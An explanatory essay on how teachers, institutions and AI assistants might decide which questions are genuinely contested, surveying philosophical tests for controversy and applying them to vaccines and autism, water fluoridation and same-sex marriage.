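# Deciding which questions count as genuinely contested

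## What does it mean to call a question contested, and why must someone decide?

Teachers, encyclopedia editors, journalists and the developers of AI assistants all sort questions into those they answer outright and those for which they present several answers. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, has to do this every time a user asks a question. One user might ask whether childhood vaccines cause autism, another whether her town should add fluoride to the public water supply to reduce tooth decay, and a third whether the law should let same-sex couples marry. For each question, the assistant can state an answer or lay out the main answers and the reasons behind them, and either choice places the question in one of the two groups.

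### Disputed and reasonably disputed

People argue about all three questions, so the existence of an argument does not distinguish them. In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,904 American adults about the claim that vaccines for diseases such as measles cause autism. According to International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026), 68 percent called the claim false, 13 percent called it true and 19 percent were not sure. Thirteen percent of American adults is tens of millions of people, but their number does not establish whether any of them has good grounds for the belief.

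A question is *genuinely contested* when informed people can disagree about it without any of them being unreasonable. It is *settled* when the evidence and arguments support one answer well enough for a careful speaker to state it as the answer, even though later evidence could overturn it. Neither definition depends on how many people disagree. Millions of people may reject the answer to a settled question, and a genuinely contested question may go unargued for decades because everyone in one society happens to agree. Both definitions need a test for what counts as "unreasonable" and "well enough", and philosophers have proposed several.

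The vaccine question shows why "settled" cannot mean "proved beyond all doubt". Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, told readers of its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. In the replacement, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC dismisses its earlier assurance as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers have not ruled out a link. For *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo*, Rubio (2026) consulted experts who regard this as a rhetorical trap. Nobody can prove that an association is absent, just as nobody can prove that a person is unable to fly,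 but researchers can discard a hypothesis once enough evidence accumulates against it. If "not ruled out" were enough to make a question open, no question about whether something is harmless could ever be settled.

The evidence on this question is extensive. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) includes a statement from Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people. Rubio describes a 2019 Danish study of every child born in Denmark to a Danish-born mother between 1999 and 2010. The study found no higher risk of autism among children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, including those with an autistic sibling.

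The CDC has a better argument further down its page, which is that MMR is only one vaccine. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTaP), and federal reviewers came to the same view in 2014 and 2021. A narrow question can be less settled than the broad one that contains it, but this gap does little to reopen the broad question. The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned a new literature review, *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025), and its independent vaccine safety committee found no evidence of a causal link across 31 studies. CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* reports that the committee also looked separately at the aluminum compounds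 in some vaccines, using work that included nationwide Danish data on children born from 1997 to 2018, and found no association. That finding is relevant to DTaP, which contains aluminum, the first mechanism on the CDC's own list for further study. The CDC does cite a raised risk of Asperger's syndrome in one supplementary figure of a Danish aluminum study, but one result picked out of many comparisons is weak evidence, since a few will look significant by chance.

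The agency adds, correctly, that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. But researchers can rule out a proposed cause long before they find the actual ones.

### Agreement among experts and among the public

*Expert consensus* is very wide agreement among the people trained to assess a claim, while polls measure public agreement. On vaccines and autism, the public leans the same way as experts but much less firmly. A June 2026 poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization, found that 66 percent of adults had heard the false claim that researchers had proved that MMR vaccines cause autism. A KFF news release reports that at least half the public rates this claim, and each of three other false claims about vaccines, only "probably true" or "probably false".

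Public belief can be a reason to investigate something without being evidence about it. The CDC mentions, as background to its revision, that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a part. A health agency should respond to a worry that common. But a parent whose child is vaccinated in the first two years of life and diagnosed later would see the same sequence whether or not the vaccine caused the autism, so researchers compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones.

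An official position can also differ from expert consensus. Under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a health secretary who had long campaigned against vaccines, the CDC changed its wording on vaccines and autism overnight, with no equally sudden change in the research. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reports autism researchers' objections that the new page gives a false picture of their field.

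It is harder to say who the experts on the marriage question would be. Psychologists can study how children fare with two mothers or two fathers, and lawyers can explain what a statute provides, but it is much less clear that any training gives a person comparable authority over what marriage ought to be.

### Questions of fact, of morality and of policy

A factual question is about how the world is, such as whether childhood vaccines cause autism. A moral question is about what is right, fair or good, such as whether it is unjust to deny marriage to same-sex couples. A policy question is about what a government or other institution should do, and it usually includes both factual and moral questions.

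The dispute over fluoridation divides fairly easily into questions of fact and questions of value. More than one in five American children aged two to five have tooth decay, and poorer children have more of it, according to *Oral Fluoride and Community Water Fluoridation Access Among Children* (2026), an article in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. How much decay a town prevents by adding fluoride is a factual question. So is whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter, the concentration at issue in American litigation, harms anyone who drinks it. Even if the townspeople agreed on both answers, they could still disagree about how much possible harm to some children would be worth accepting for healthier teeth in others, or about whether a town may put anything into everybody's water over the objections of a few.

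Questions of fact and value can be hard to separate in a legal standard. Edward Chen, a federal trial judge in California, found that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per liter presents an "unreasonable risk", as the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court above him, recounts. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, Chen wrote that his finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health". The likelihood of injury is a question of fact, but whether a risk of that size is reasonable to run depends partly on what people value. The appeals court threw out Chen's order in May 2026 but did not decide whether the risk is unreasonable, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* points out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is conducting its own assessment of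 fluoride's toxicity, which Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* describes.

A policy question can therefore be unsettled even when a fact relevant to it is settled. Someone may accept every study on vaccines and autism and still doubt that a state should require vaccination for school, because she gives more weight to parental authority. But a policy argument fails if it depends on a false factual claim. President Trump publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism and in August 2026 ordered changes to how American children receive them. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that Kennedy's research, conducted out of public view, had yet to produce evidence of a link. Other arguments for changing the schedule might be good or bad, but they would have to be judged without the claim that vaccines cause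 autism.

Whether the law should permit same-sex marriage is a moral question at heart, but it also involves factual premises. Where the law already permits it, an assistant can state that as a fact, but the user asked what the law should be. An assistant therefore often has to decide which parts of a question are contested instead of classifying the whole question. A good reply on fluoridation might state the dental benefit plainly, report what researchers know and do not know about harm at low doses, and then present the issue of consent as contested.

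### Two ways to get it wrong

*False balance* is the error of presenting a settled question as open. An assistant makes this error if it tells a parent that some researchers suspect vaccines of causing autism while others disagree, and says nothing more. The CDC made the same error on its revised page, with the reach of a national agency. The people most at risk are children, both those whose parents decide against vaccination and those who catch measles from them. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm predicted in Scientific American that "children will die" because of what the change signals about truth in discussions of vaccines. KFF reports that 57 percent of parents who skip or delay recommended vaccines believe or lean toward believing that MMR vaccines cause autism, compared with 30 percent of parents who keep up to date. This gap suggests that the belief influences some parents' decisions,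 but it does not show how many. Some parents may have skipped the vaccine first and found the reason afterwards.

*Premature closure* is the error of presenting an open question as settled. Suppose the assistant tells the user that of course her town should fluoridate, because dentists have shown that fluoride protects teeth. Even if the dental claim is correct, the assistant has answered a question about risk and consent as though it were about teeth, and a resident who objects on grounds of consent will think her objection is mere ignorance. An assistant that told her fluoridation is an obvious poisoning of children would make the same mistake in the other direction. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the mistake affects everyone who drank the water or went without it, and people find it later than they might have, because few keep checking an answer they believe to be final.

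If a developer requires more evidence before an assistant may call a question settled, the assistant will treat fewer questions as settled too early but present more well-supported findings as two-sided debates. Requiring less evidence has the opposite effect. Only better judgment about particular questions reduces both errors at once. The harms also differ in how easy they are to see. Epidemiologists can count measles cases, but the harm from a debate that never took place may go unnoticed until somebody overturns the accepted answer.

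### Why declining to sort is still sorting

An assistant cannot avoid deciding which questions are contested by giving both sides of everything. Philosophers of education have debated the same issue for teachers. Michael Hand distinguishes *directive* teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from *non-directive* teaching, which aims only at their understanding it. Two critics, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, asked for finer categories. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) recounts Hand's reply that a teacher either intends to impart a belief or does not, and that no other option exists.

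Tillson's minor objection to this reply is that Hand's later wording defines non-directive teaching as intending *not* to persuade, which is more than lacking the intention to persuade. A teacher might have neither the intention to persuade nor the intention not to. Tillson's larger complaint is that intentions alone give little guidance, since two teachers could behave identically in class and differ only in what they intended. He looks instead for conduct that an observer could check, such as marking a pupil's answer correct or incorrect.

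For an assistant, the observable version seems the right one, because the user sees only the reply. A reply that gives the case for a vaccine–autism link and then the case against it, at equal length, marks neither as wrong. A parent with no other information would sensibly conclude that the experts are divided, so giving both sides equal space classifies the question as open. Refusing to reply avoids saying anything false, but it leaves the parent with whatever she had already heard, and two in three American adults have heard the false claim linking MMR to autism. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues similarly about politics that a model that refuses to engage with some arguments fails to respect the user's independence or help her form a judgment.

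A more promising approach is to express degrees of confidence. An assistant could say that the evidence overwhelmingly favors one answer, or leans slightly toward it, without calling the question "settled" or "open". This is often better than a blunt verdict, but someone must still decide how strongly the evidence favors an answer and when a minority view is no longer worth mentioning.

### One decision, many conversations

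A teacher who misclassifies a question misleads a class of perhaps thirty, and next year's teacher may correct the mistake. Teachers also err in different directions, so across a country their mistakes partly cancel out. A widely used assistant gives much the same answer to everyone. If two million people ask it a question it has misclassified, and one in a thousand acts on the answer, the mistake influences two thousand decisions in the same direction. Each conversation is also private, so no editor or classmate is there to object.

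Anthropic describes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation on the company's own site. A single sentence there can change how the model handles a whole class of questions. The company warns that the method is not foolproof and that outside businesses building on its models may set different standards, so the handling is far from uniform, though still much more uniform than among teachers. Correct classifications also reach more people at this scale, and a parent who asks about autism at two in the morning can get a straight answer when no pediatrician is available.

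Many institutions made such decisions before assistants existed. Schools choose which topics pupils debate and which they learn as fact. Encyclopedias divide space among competing views. Broadcasters and newspapers decide whether to present an opposing view alongside a claim. Fact-checkers publish verdicts, as when FactCheck.org judged the CDC's new wording misleading in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025). Social media platforms choose which posts to label and whose expertise to rely on. Health agencies and scientific committees announce what the evidence supports. Courts rule on what the parties before them have proved. Legislatures can settle policy without resolving the underlying dispute, as Utah and Florida did when they banned fluoridation. AI developers now write their own rules, such as Anthropic's instruction that Claude should try to present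 multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

An assistant cannot rely entirely on these institutions to decide which questions are contested, because they do not always agree. In November 2025 the CDC declared it an open question whether vaccines cause autism, and within a month the WHO's committee reaffirmed that the evidence shows no causal link. A developer who tells an assistant to follow the health authorities must still choose which one.

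## By what test is a question genuinely contested?

The most developed answers come from the philosophy of education, because teachers must decide whether to present a topic as open before planning a lesson on it. Philosophers in this field call a genuinely contested question "controversial" and have proposed at least five tests for identifying one.

### Five tests

On the *behavioral criterion*, a question is contested if a number of people disagree about it. Charles Bailey proposed this test in 1971. Bertucio (2016) writes in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* that Bailey thought the "social fact" of dispute could occur in any area of knowledge. The test is easy to apply because nobody has to assess the merits of either side, but for the same reason it produces bad results. Whether the Holocaust happened would count as controversial, because some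 people deny it. In 2014 eighth-grade pupils in California actually had to examine whether the Holocaust occurred or was propaganda for political and financial gain. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, asks how many people must disagree, and whether their disagreement must be reasonable.

The behavioral criterion can also wrongly classify open questions as closed. Michael Hand observes that many questions with several possible answers are too remote from people's concerns for anyone to argue about them.

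Under the *epistemic criterion*, which Robert Dearden proposed in 1981, a question is contested if "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to reason". By "reason" he meant the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far. A question's status can therefore change as knowledge grows. People could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon, but on at least some points they no longer can. Anyone who defines a genuinely contested question as one on which informed people can reasonably disagree is in effect using Dearden's test.

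Under the *political criterion*, a moral question is contested if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as freedom and equality, do not entail an answer to it. Teachers would then endorse only those moral principles that the state may enforce. In *Criteria for Controversy*, Anders and Shudak object that the results would change with public opinion. In their example, divorce went from clearly wrong to controversial to clearly permissible as attitudes toward family stability changed. The objection counts against a version of the test that defines public values as whatever most citizens currently believe. But Petrovic has defended a version based on liberal principles, and a society can violate those for generations without changing what they imply.

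Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied high school social studies teachers for their book *The Political Classroom*, separate empirical questions from policy questions. They say teachers should treat an empirical question as settled once evidence has answered it, even if a political party resists the answer. They consider a policy question open if it is *politically authentic*, meaning that it has traction in public life, whether on ballots, in courts, in legislatures, in party platforms or in political movements. As Bertucio notes, they accept that pupils will then debate some irrational positions, because they want to prepare pupils for the debates that citizens actually have.

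Trevor Cooling proposed the *diversity criterion* in *What is a controversial issue?* (2012), with religious belief particularly in mind. On his test, a question is contested if there is significant disagreement about it between communities of belief that value giving reasons and are committed to living peacefully with others.

### Hand's case for the epistemic criterion

Dearden worried that the behavioral criterion would encourage people to think that truth is just whatever some group regards as true. Hand thought this objection needed a premise explaining why that would be bad, and in a 2008 article he supplied one about the purpose of education. His argument runs roughly as follows:

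1. The central aim of education is to give students the ability and the inclination to think and act rationally.
2. Teachers pursue this aim by showing students the evidence for a claim and helping them judge it. They should encourage belief when the evidence is strong enough, and only then.
3. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree gives students the impression that consensus, and not evidence or argument, justifies belief.
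4. A teacher who endorses a claim on weak or ambiguous evidence also undermines the aim of rationality.
5. Teachers should therefore teach a claim as true when denying it would be contrary to reason, and teach a question as controversial when contrary answers to it are reasonable.

Hand has a separate argument against the political criterion. The distinction between public and private values marks the limits of what a state may force people to do. A teacher who argues for a moral view is giving advice and information, not commands, so Hand thinks the distinction is irrelevant to what she may argue for.

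Tillson agrees with much of Hand's conclusion but rejects the reasoning. He endorses Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith's reply to the claim that neutrality damages rationality. When a mathematics teacher sets a problem and withholds the answer, her pupils conclude that she wants them to find it, not that no answer exists. Tillson adds that endorsing a claim on ambiguous evidence need not involve irrational persuasion. Hand allows that people can reasonably hold some religious beliefs on ambiguous evidence. If so, a teacher could presumably bring a pupil to such a belief by offering the same reasons.

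Tillson's replacement argument is based on harm. He calls a proposition *momentous* if being wrong or uninformed about it is likely to seriously harm people, and his main example is that smoking greatly raises the risk of cancer. If only doctors knew this and didn't tell people unless asked, they would be failing morally. He argues that leaving pupils with false beliefs about momentous propositions is immoral as well as bad teaching.

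This argument applies to an AI assistant more easily than Hand's does. A user may not have come for an education in rational thinking, but a wrong answer can badly harm a parent deciding about the MMR vaccine, whatever she came for. Tillson himself, however, writes that he is much less clear about the criterion's importance outside teaching.

### Who decides what is contrary to reason?

David Archard objected in 1998 that sincere and careful people may never agree on whether a reason is good or bad. Hand replies that conscientious people have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good.

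Bertucio finds this reply implausible, given how people argue about abortion, euthanasia, same-sex marriage and torture. He relies on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that the parties to modern moral debates start from different premises and have no common standard for comparing them. Without such a standard, Bertucio thinks, anyone who calls a moral question closed is only stating a preference. The epistemic criterion would then reduce to the behavioral one, and the majority of educators, or the loudest, would decide what is controversial.

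I think this proves less than Bertucio claims, since lasting disagreement about moral reasons does not show that all of them are equally good. But he is right that somebody has to apply the test, and that person may mistake a local consensus for what reason supports. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a response to Hand about classroom discussion of ethics, likewise argues that in practice teachers sometimes misjudge controversial moral standards as uncontroversial. Bertucio concedes that the test is less problematic for scientific questions, where better experiments and instruments gradually produce agreement.

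Dearden acknowledged that serious people might disagree about whether a question is controversial, and asked whether a vote or a panel of experts could decide. Under Anders and Shudak's "theoretic" criterion, a dispute is controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree. Tillson also wants teachers to defer to expert consensus, because no teacher can personally evaluate the evidence on vaccines, climate and evolution. Deference works well for the vaccine question but less well for the marriage question, where people would first have to agree on who the experts are.

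Dearden's definition also seems to assume that the same evidence can make two contrary answers reasonable. Tillson doubts this in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*. He argues that if two theories explain the evidence equally well, a rational person should suspend judgment between them. He would have teachers encourage confidence in proportion to the evidence, so telling pupils that a theory is as likely as not to be true would count as giving an answer. Teachers would leave a question open only when the balance of probabilities is itself indeterminate. On this view, far fewer factual questions are contested, although many remain uncertain.

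### Is the test unfair to religious belief?

Hand holds that the evidence for many religious claims is ambiguous and that teachers should present those claims non-directively. Cooling objects to his excluding, as unreasonable, moral arguments that rest on the authority of scripture. A pupil who thinks that the Bible settles what marriage is would find her main reason ruled out before the discussion started. Cooling thinks this approach relies too heavily on reason to settle questions and neglects fairness.

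In *Religion, reason and non-directive teaching* (2014), Hand answered Cooling's objections. His central reply, as Tillson summarizes it, is that Cooling's standard would distort pupils' sense of how much confidence a given amount of evidence justifies. Tillson adds that a commitment to peaceful coexistence is "startlingly undemanding". A community can be peaceful, value reasoned argument and still be wrong about a matter of fact. Cooling responded in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) that Hand had misunderstood his intention.

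Hand and Tillson are more convincing than Cooling on factual questions. Cooling's worry is harder to dismiss for moral questions, because excluding scripture as a reason already takes a position on what can justify a moral belief. Someone could share the concern for fairness without accepting the diversity criterion, for instance by explaining a religious argument accurately without treating it as decisive.

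### Compulsion, ballots and public reason

Some philosophers think the state should not teach everything the evidence supports. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens, who work in the tradition of John Rawls, argue that education policy must be acceptable to all "politically reasonable" citizens, meaning those committed to freedom, equality and fair cooperation. Citizens must fund public schools through taxes, and it seems wrong to make them support the teaching of doctrines they reject. Hand's remark that teaching is only advice does not fully answer this concern, since the advice comes from an institution that people are forced to fund.

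An obvious problem is that someone can be committed to freedom and equality and still believe that flu vaccines cause autism. Clayton answers that the state may take a stand on claims that bear on how citizens must treat one another. Parents have a duty not to endanger other people's children, so schools may teach the truth about vaccines.

Tillson replies that a government must judge whether a belief is true before it can decide whether the belief would lead citizens to neglect their duties. Suppose citizens disagree about whether a supplement makes medical treatment more effective. To tell whether denying this in schools would do harm, officials must estimate how probable it is, and that estimate relies on a judgment that some reasonable citizens reject. Tillson concludes that public-reason liberals must either let a great many false views count as open or give up the requirement of acceptability.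 They could answer that officials may assess a disputed claim without having schools teach it, but Clayton and Stevens would have to weaken their requirement to say this, because the requirement covers the judgments a policy relies on as well as those it promotes.

Tillson also argues that self-determination supports teaching contested truths, because people cannot fully choose their own ends without knowing the relevant facts. The argument from compulsion applies less directly to an AI company than to a public school, because the company does not tax its users.

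Hess and McAvoy have a different reason for keeping some questions open. If a state is about to vote on a constitutional amendment on marriage, they say, a teacher does not prepare her students for politics by asserting that there is one right answer. Tillson responds that the epistemic criterion concerns what students should come to believe and does not settle how to teach them. A class can thoroughly debate a question that its teacher regards as closed. This approach works better over a school year than in a single reply from an assistant, which may be all that a user reads.

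### Is there a single criterion at all?

Hand continues to defend his position. In *Revisited* (2025), an essay in the February 2026 issue of *Educational Theory*, he surveys the objections to his 2008 article and concentrates on one that he calls the "value worry", which he argues is unsuccessful. He has also written a chapter titled *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?*

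Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, thinks the debate rests on the mistaken assumptions that there should be one criterion for all contexts, that philosophers can prescribe it in advance, and that teachers can deduce from it what to do in class. He thinks teachers should work out both their aims and their methods within the situation they face.

He is right that teachers do not work by deduction, and context matters for assistants too. A user preparing both sides of a school debate on vaccines needs a different reply from a parent deciding whether to vaccinate, but the evidence on whether vaccines cause autism is the same for both. A developer also cannot leave everything to context, because an assistant used by millions of people will follow some general pattern whether or not anyone chose it. Without a criterion, it would be hard to say which departures from that pattern were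 mistakes.

### The three examples under each test

None of these philosophers applied every test to vaccines, fluoridation and marriage, so I applied their definitions myself for most of the entries below, and some of the results are debatable.

| Test | Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | Should public water be fluoridated? | Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | Contested | Contested | Contested |
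| Epistemic | Settled: no | Contested, though parts may be settled | Philosophers disagree |
| Political | Does not apply | Contested | Probably settled: yes |
| Politically authentic | Settled: no, as an empirical question | Contested where it is a live political issue | Contested where it is a live political issue |
| Diversity | Probably settled: no | Unclear | Contested |

The vaccine question shows how the behavioral criterion differs from the others. The minority of American adults who call the claim true may be large enough to make it contested if the test is how many people believe it, but their number is irrelevant to a test based on evidence. The entry for the diversity criterion is less secure, because the question would become contested again if a peaceful community that valued reasoned argument rejected the research.

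Fluoridation counts as contested on most of the tests, though for different reasons. It is open on the epistemic criterion because of the issues of risk and consent, and public values include both children's health and freedom from imposed treatment. It is also politically authentic, since Utah and Florida have legislated on it. The diversity criterion gives no clear result because the disagreement is not obviously between communities of belief.

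The choice of test matters most for same-sex marriage. Petrovic writes that homosexuality is non-controversial on both the epistemic and the political criterion, and Hand finds no reasonable arguments against it. Their view extends easily to marriage law, though a person could accept it and still dispute same-sex marriage. Yet Anders and Shudak, applying the same epistemic criterion, list same-sex marriage with abortion and gun rights as controversial, on the grounds that people reach contrary positions through rational thought. On Hess and McAvoy's test, a new ballot measure could reopen the marriage question even if no one had produced a new argument.

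### What each test needs as input

To apply the behavioral criterion, a system needs polling data, a population and a threshold. The data are easy to collect, but someone must choose the population and the threshold, and a question contested in one country may not be contested in another. The politically authentic test requires a current record of ballots, bills, lawsuits and party platforms for a particular place. A system could search for these, though it would first have to decide whether a question is empirical or about policy.

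The remaining tests require more judgment. To apply the diversity criterion, someone must decide which communities value reasons and peaceful coexistence. The political criterion requires a statement of public values and an argument about what they entail. The epistemic criterion requires the relevant evidence and arguments, and a judgment about whether a well-informed person could reasonably reach a different answer. A system can't make that judgment just by counting how many people disagree. Expert surveys can replace part of it with a measurement, but someone must first decide whose expertise is relevant.

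Counting still helps teachers decide whether to raise a subject at all. Tillson advises teachers whose pupils already believe the Holocaust happened not to ask whether it did, because the question would suggest doubt. If pupils falsely believe that it didn't happen, or are close to believing so, he thinks teachers should raise the subject to correct them.

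## Can facts be separated from values, and can a moral question be settled?

Applying the epistemic criterion takes judgment on every question, so a developer might prefer the simpler rule of stating facts and giving balanced answers to questions of value. An assistant following this rule would tell a parent that vaccines do not cause autism, and would present both sides to a user who asks whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry. The rule assumes that facts can be cleanly separated from values and that questions of value are always open.

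### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone should do. For example, the fact that fluoride prevents cavities does not entail that a town should add it to the water. The argument needs another premise, such as that towns should prevent disease in children when they can do it cheaply and safely.

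Looking for the missing premise is a good habit, but Hume's gap does not prove that every statement is either purely factual or purely evaluative. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that some statements are both. A historian who calls a king cruel is describing him in a way readers can check against the record, and she is also condemning him. Some philosophers, such as R. M. Hare, tried to split words like this into a neutral description and a judgment, so that "cruel" would mean "causes great suffering" plus disapproval. Putnam answered that the neutral description picks out the wrong cases. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anesthesia, but most of them were not cruel. Someone who didn't understand what is bad about cruelty would not know how to apply the word to a new case.

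"Safe" works similarly. Nothing people drink is free of risk, so calling water safe means that its risks are low enough to accept. An assistant can still call the MMR vaccine safe, because it is safe by almost any standard a sensible person would use. When the answer depends on the standard, the assistant should say which standard it is using.

### How much evidence is enough?

Values also affect when someone may call a factual claim established. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, and since no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should want much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call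 the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

Richard Jeffrey gave the main reply in 1956, arguing that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let doctors, regulators or voters decide whether to act on it. Jeffrey pointed out that one finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all. This applies well to an assistant, which may get the same question about fluoride from a pregnant woman and from a member of a town council.

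Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a claim, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey could answer that being 80 percent confident of something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence. Heather Douglas's objection, from 2000, is harder to answer because it concerns choices that scientists make before they calculate any probability. In research on whether dioxin causes liver cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Calling the borderline slides malignant risks exaggerating the danger, and calling them benign risks missing it. In Douglas's view, values can affect how much evidence to demand, but wanting a result is never evidence for it.

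Inductive risk hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is on vaccines and autism, but it matters a great deal for a question like the one before Judge Chen in 2024. He ruled against fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per liter (mg/L) because "there is not enough of a margin" of safety at that level, as quoted by Beveridge & Diamond. Regulators often set limits at a tenth or less of the lowest dose known to do harm. Researchers have linked fluoride to lower IQ above 1.5 mg/L, and a tenth of that is 0.15 mg/L, far below what dentists recommend. A margin that large makes more sense for a pollutant than for something a town adds on purpose, but toxicology alone cannot determine how large the margin should be.

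### Why reasonable people disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls listed reasons why sincere and informed people may still disagree, which he called the *burdens of judgment*. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently, partly because their life experiences differ. Many concepts are vague, there are often good moral reasons on both sides, and no society has room for every value. Rawls concluded that free institutions will always produce lasting disagreement among reasonable outlooks, which he called *reasonable pluralism*. He distinguished this from the mere fact that people hold many views, some of them irrational. The burdens explain how a disagreement can be reasonable, but someone still has to check whether a particular one is.

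W. B. Gallie proposed another source of lasting disagreement in 1956. He thought that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are *essentially contested*. People use such a concept to praise something that has several valuable parts, but they rank the parts differently. One person calls a country democratic because voters can remove the government, while another looks for citizens who take part in decisions as equals. Both use the word correctly. But contested concepts still have easy cases. An assistant can say that a country whose hereditary ruler allows no elections is not a democracy, because it fails both tests.

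### What settles a moral question?

An assistant that gave both sides of every question of value would do so when a user asked whether slavery was wrong. If that reply is a mistake, at least one moral question is settled, and something must settle it.

A moral question might count as settled when nearly everyone agrees on the answer, as they now do about slavery. Tillson describes a view on which teachers should follow science on scientific questions and the community's agreement on moral ones. On that view, a teacher in a slaveholding society would have had to teach that slavery was not wrong. Agreement is better understood as evidence, which is stronger or weaker depending on how people reached it. Tillson cites work by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson on how legislators found slavery easier to uphold because they did not know about its indignities. They had not listened to the enslaved,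 so their consensus was poor evidence about slavery.

A moral question might also count as settled when one answer is well justified. The case against slavery starts from the premises that people's suffering and freedom matter, and that owning a person overrides both for someone else's gain. A skeptic can ask what justifies those premises, but every justification ends in premises that aren't justified further, and few moral arguments start from more secure ones.

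The failure of the arguments for slavery is also evidence that it was wrong. Defenders of slavery claimed that some people were slaves by nature, that Black people were inferior, that the enslaved were better off than free workers, and that scripture allowed it. Several of these arguments depended on false factual claims. Others had implications that their defenders would not have accepted. Abraham Lincoln observed in a private note that if lighter skin gave a man the right to enslave another, the first person he met with fairer skin could enslave him. The failure of these arguments would not settle the question alone, because the arguments on both sides might fail. But slavery's defenders had centuries, able advocates and a large financial motive to find a good argument. Their failure to find one, together with the strong case against slavery, settles the question, and present agreement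 adds some confirmation.

An assistant doesn't have to decide whether moral facts exist before judging whether a moral question is contested. *Moral realists* think such facts exist, and that slavery was wrong even where everyone with power approved of it. This easily explains how a whole society can be mistaken, but realists have a harder time explaining what moral facts are and how people detect them. *Anti-realists* avoid that problem by denying that there are moral facts independent of us. Some of them, like Simon Blackburn, hold that moral judgments express attitudes, and that someone with the right attitudes will still say slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. J. L. Mackie's *error theory* holds instead that all claims about objective moral values are false. If so, the slaveholder's claim of a right to own people fails along with the abolitionist's claim that slavery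 is wrong. Doubts about moral facts apply equally to every moral question, so they give no reason to treat slavery as more open than any other.

Same-sex marriage is a harder case. Natural-law philosophers such as John Finnis oppose it because they believe marriage is by nature a union of a man and a woman, oriented toward having children. Critics reply that the law has always married couples who cannot have children. Unlike many defenses of slavery, Finnis's argument does not rest on an obvious factual error, so the question depends on whether replies like this one succeed.

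### Fluoridation, part by part

The table below divides the fluoridation question into parts. "Evaluative" means that the answer depends on values that informed people can reasonably weigh differently.

| Part of the question | Status |
|---|---|
| Does fluoridated water reduce tooth decay? | Settled: yes |
| How much does it help children who use fluoride toothpaste? | Open |
| Do children exposed to more than 1.5 mg/L have lower IQs on average? | Fairly well supported, but the cause is open |
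| Does water at 0.7 mg/L lower children's IQ? | Open |
| Does fluoridation save money? | Probably, but the amount is open |
| Is the remaining risk worth taking? | Evaluative |
| May a town treat everyone without individual consent? | Evaluative |

Researchers are more certain that fluoridation benefits teeth than they are about the size of the benefit. A 2015 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical studies, found that fluoridation reduced the number of decayed, missing and filled teeth by 35 percent for baby teeth and 26 percent for permanent teeth, according to *Comments on recent community water fluoridation studies*. *Prophylaxis of caries with fluoride for children under five years* notes that all nine studies behind the figure for baby teeth were done before 2000, and six of them before 1980. Many predate the widespread use of fluoride toothpaste. In Cochrane's 2024 update,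 studies from 1975 onward suggested a benefit of about a quarter of a baby tooth per child, with a margin of error that included no benefit.

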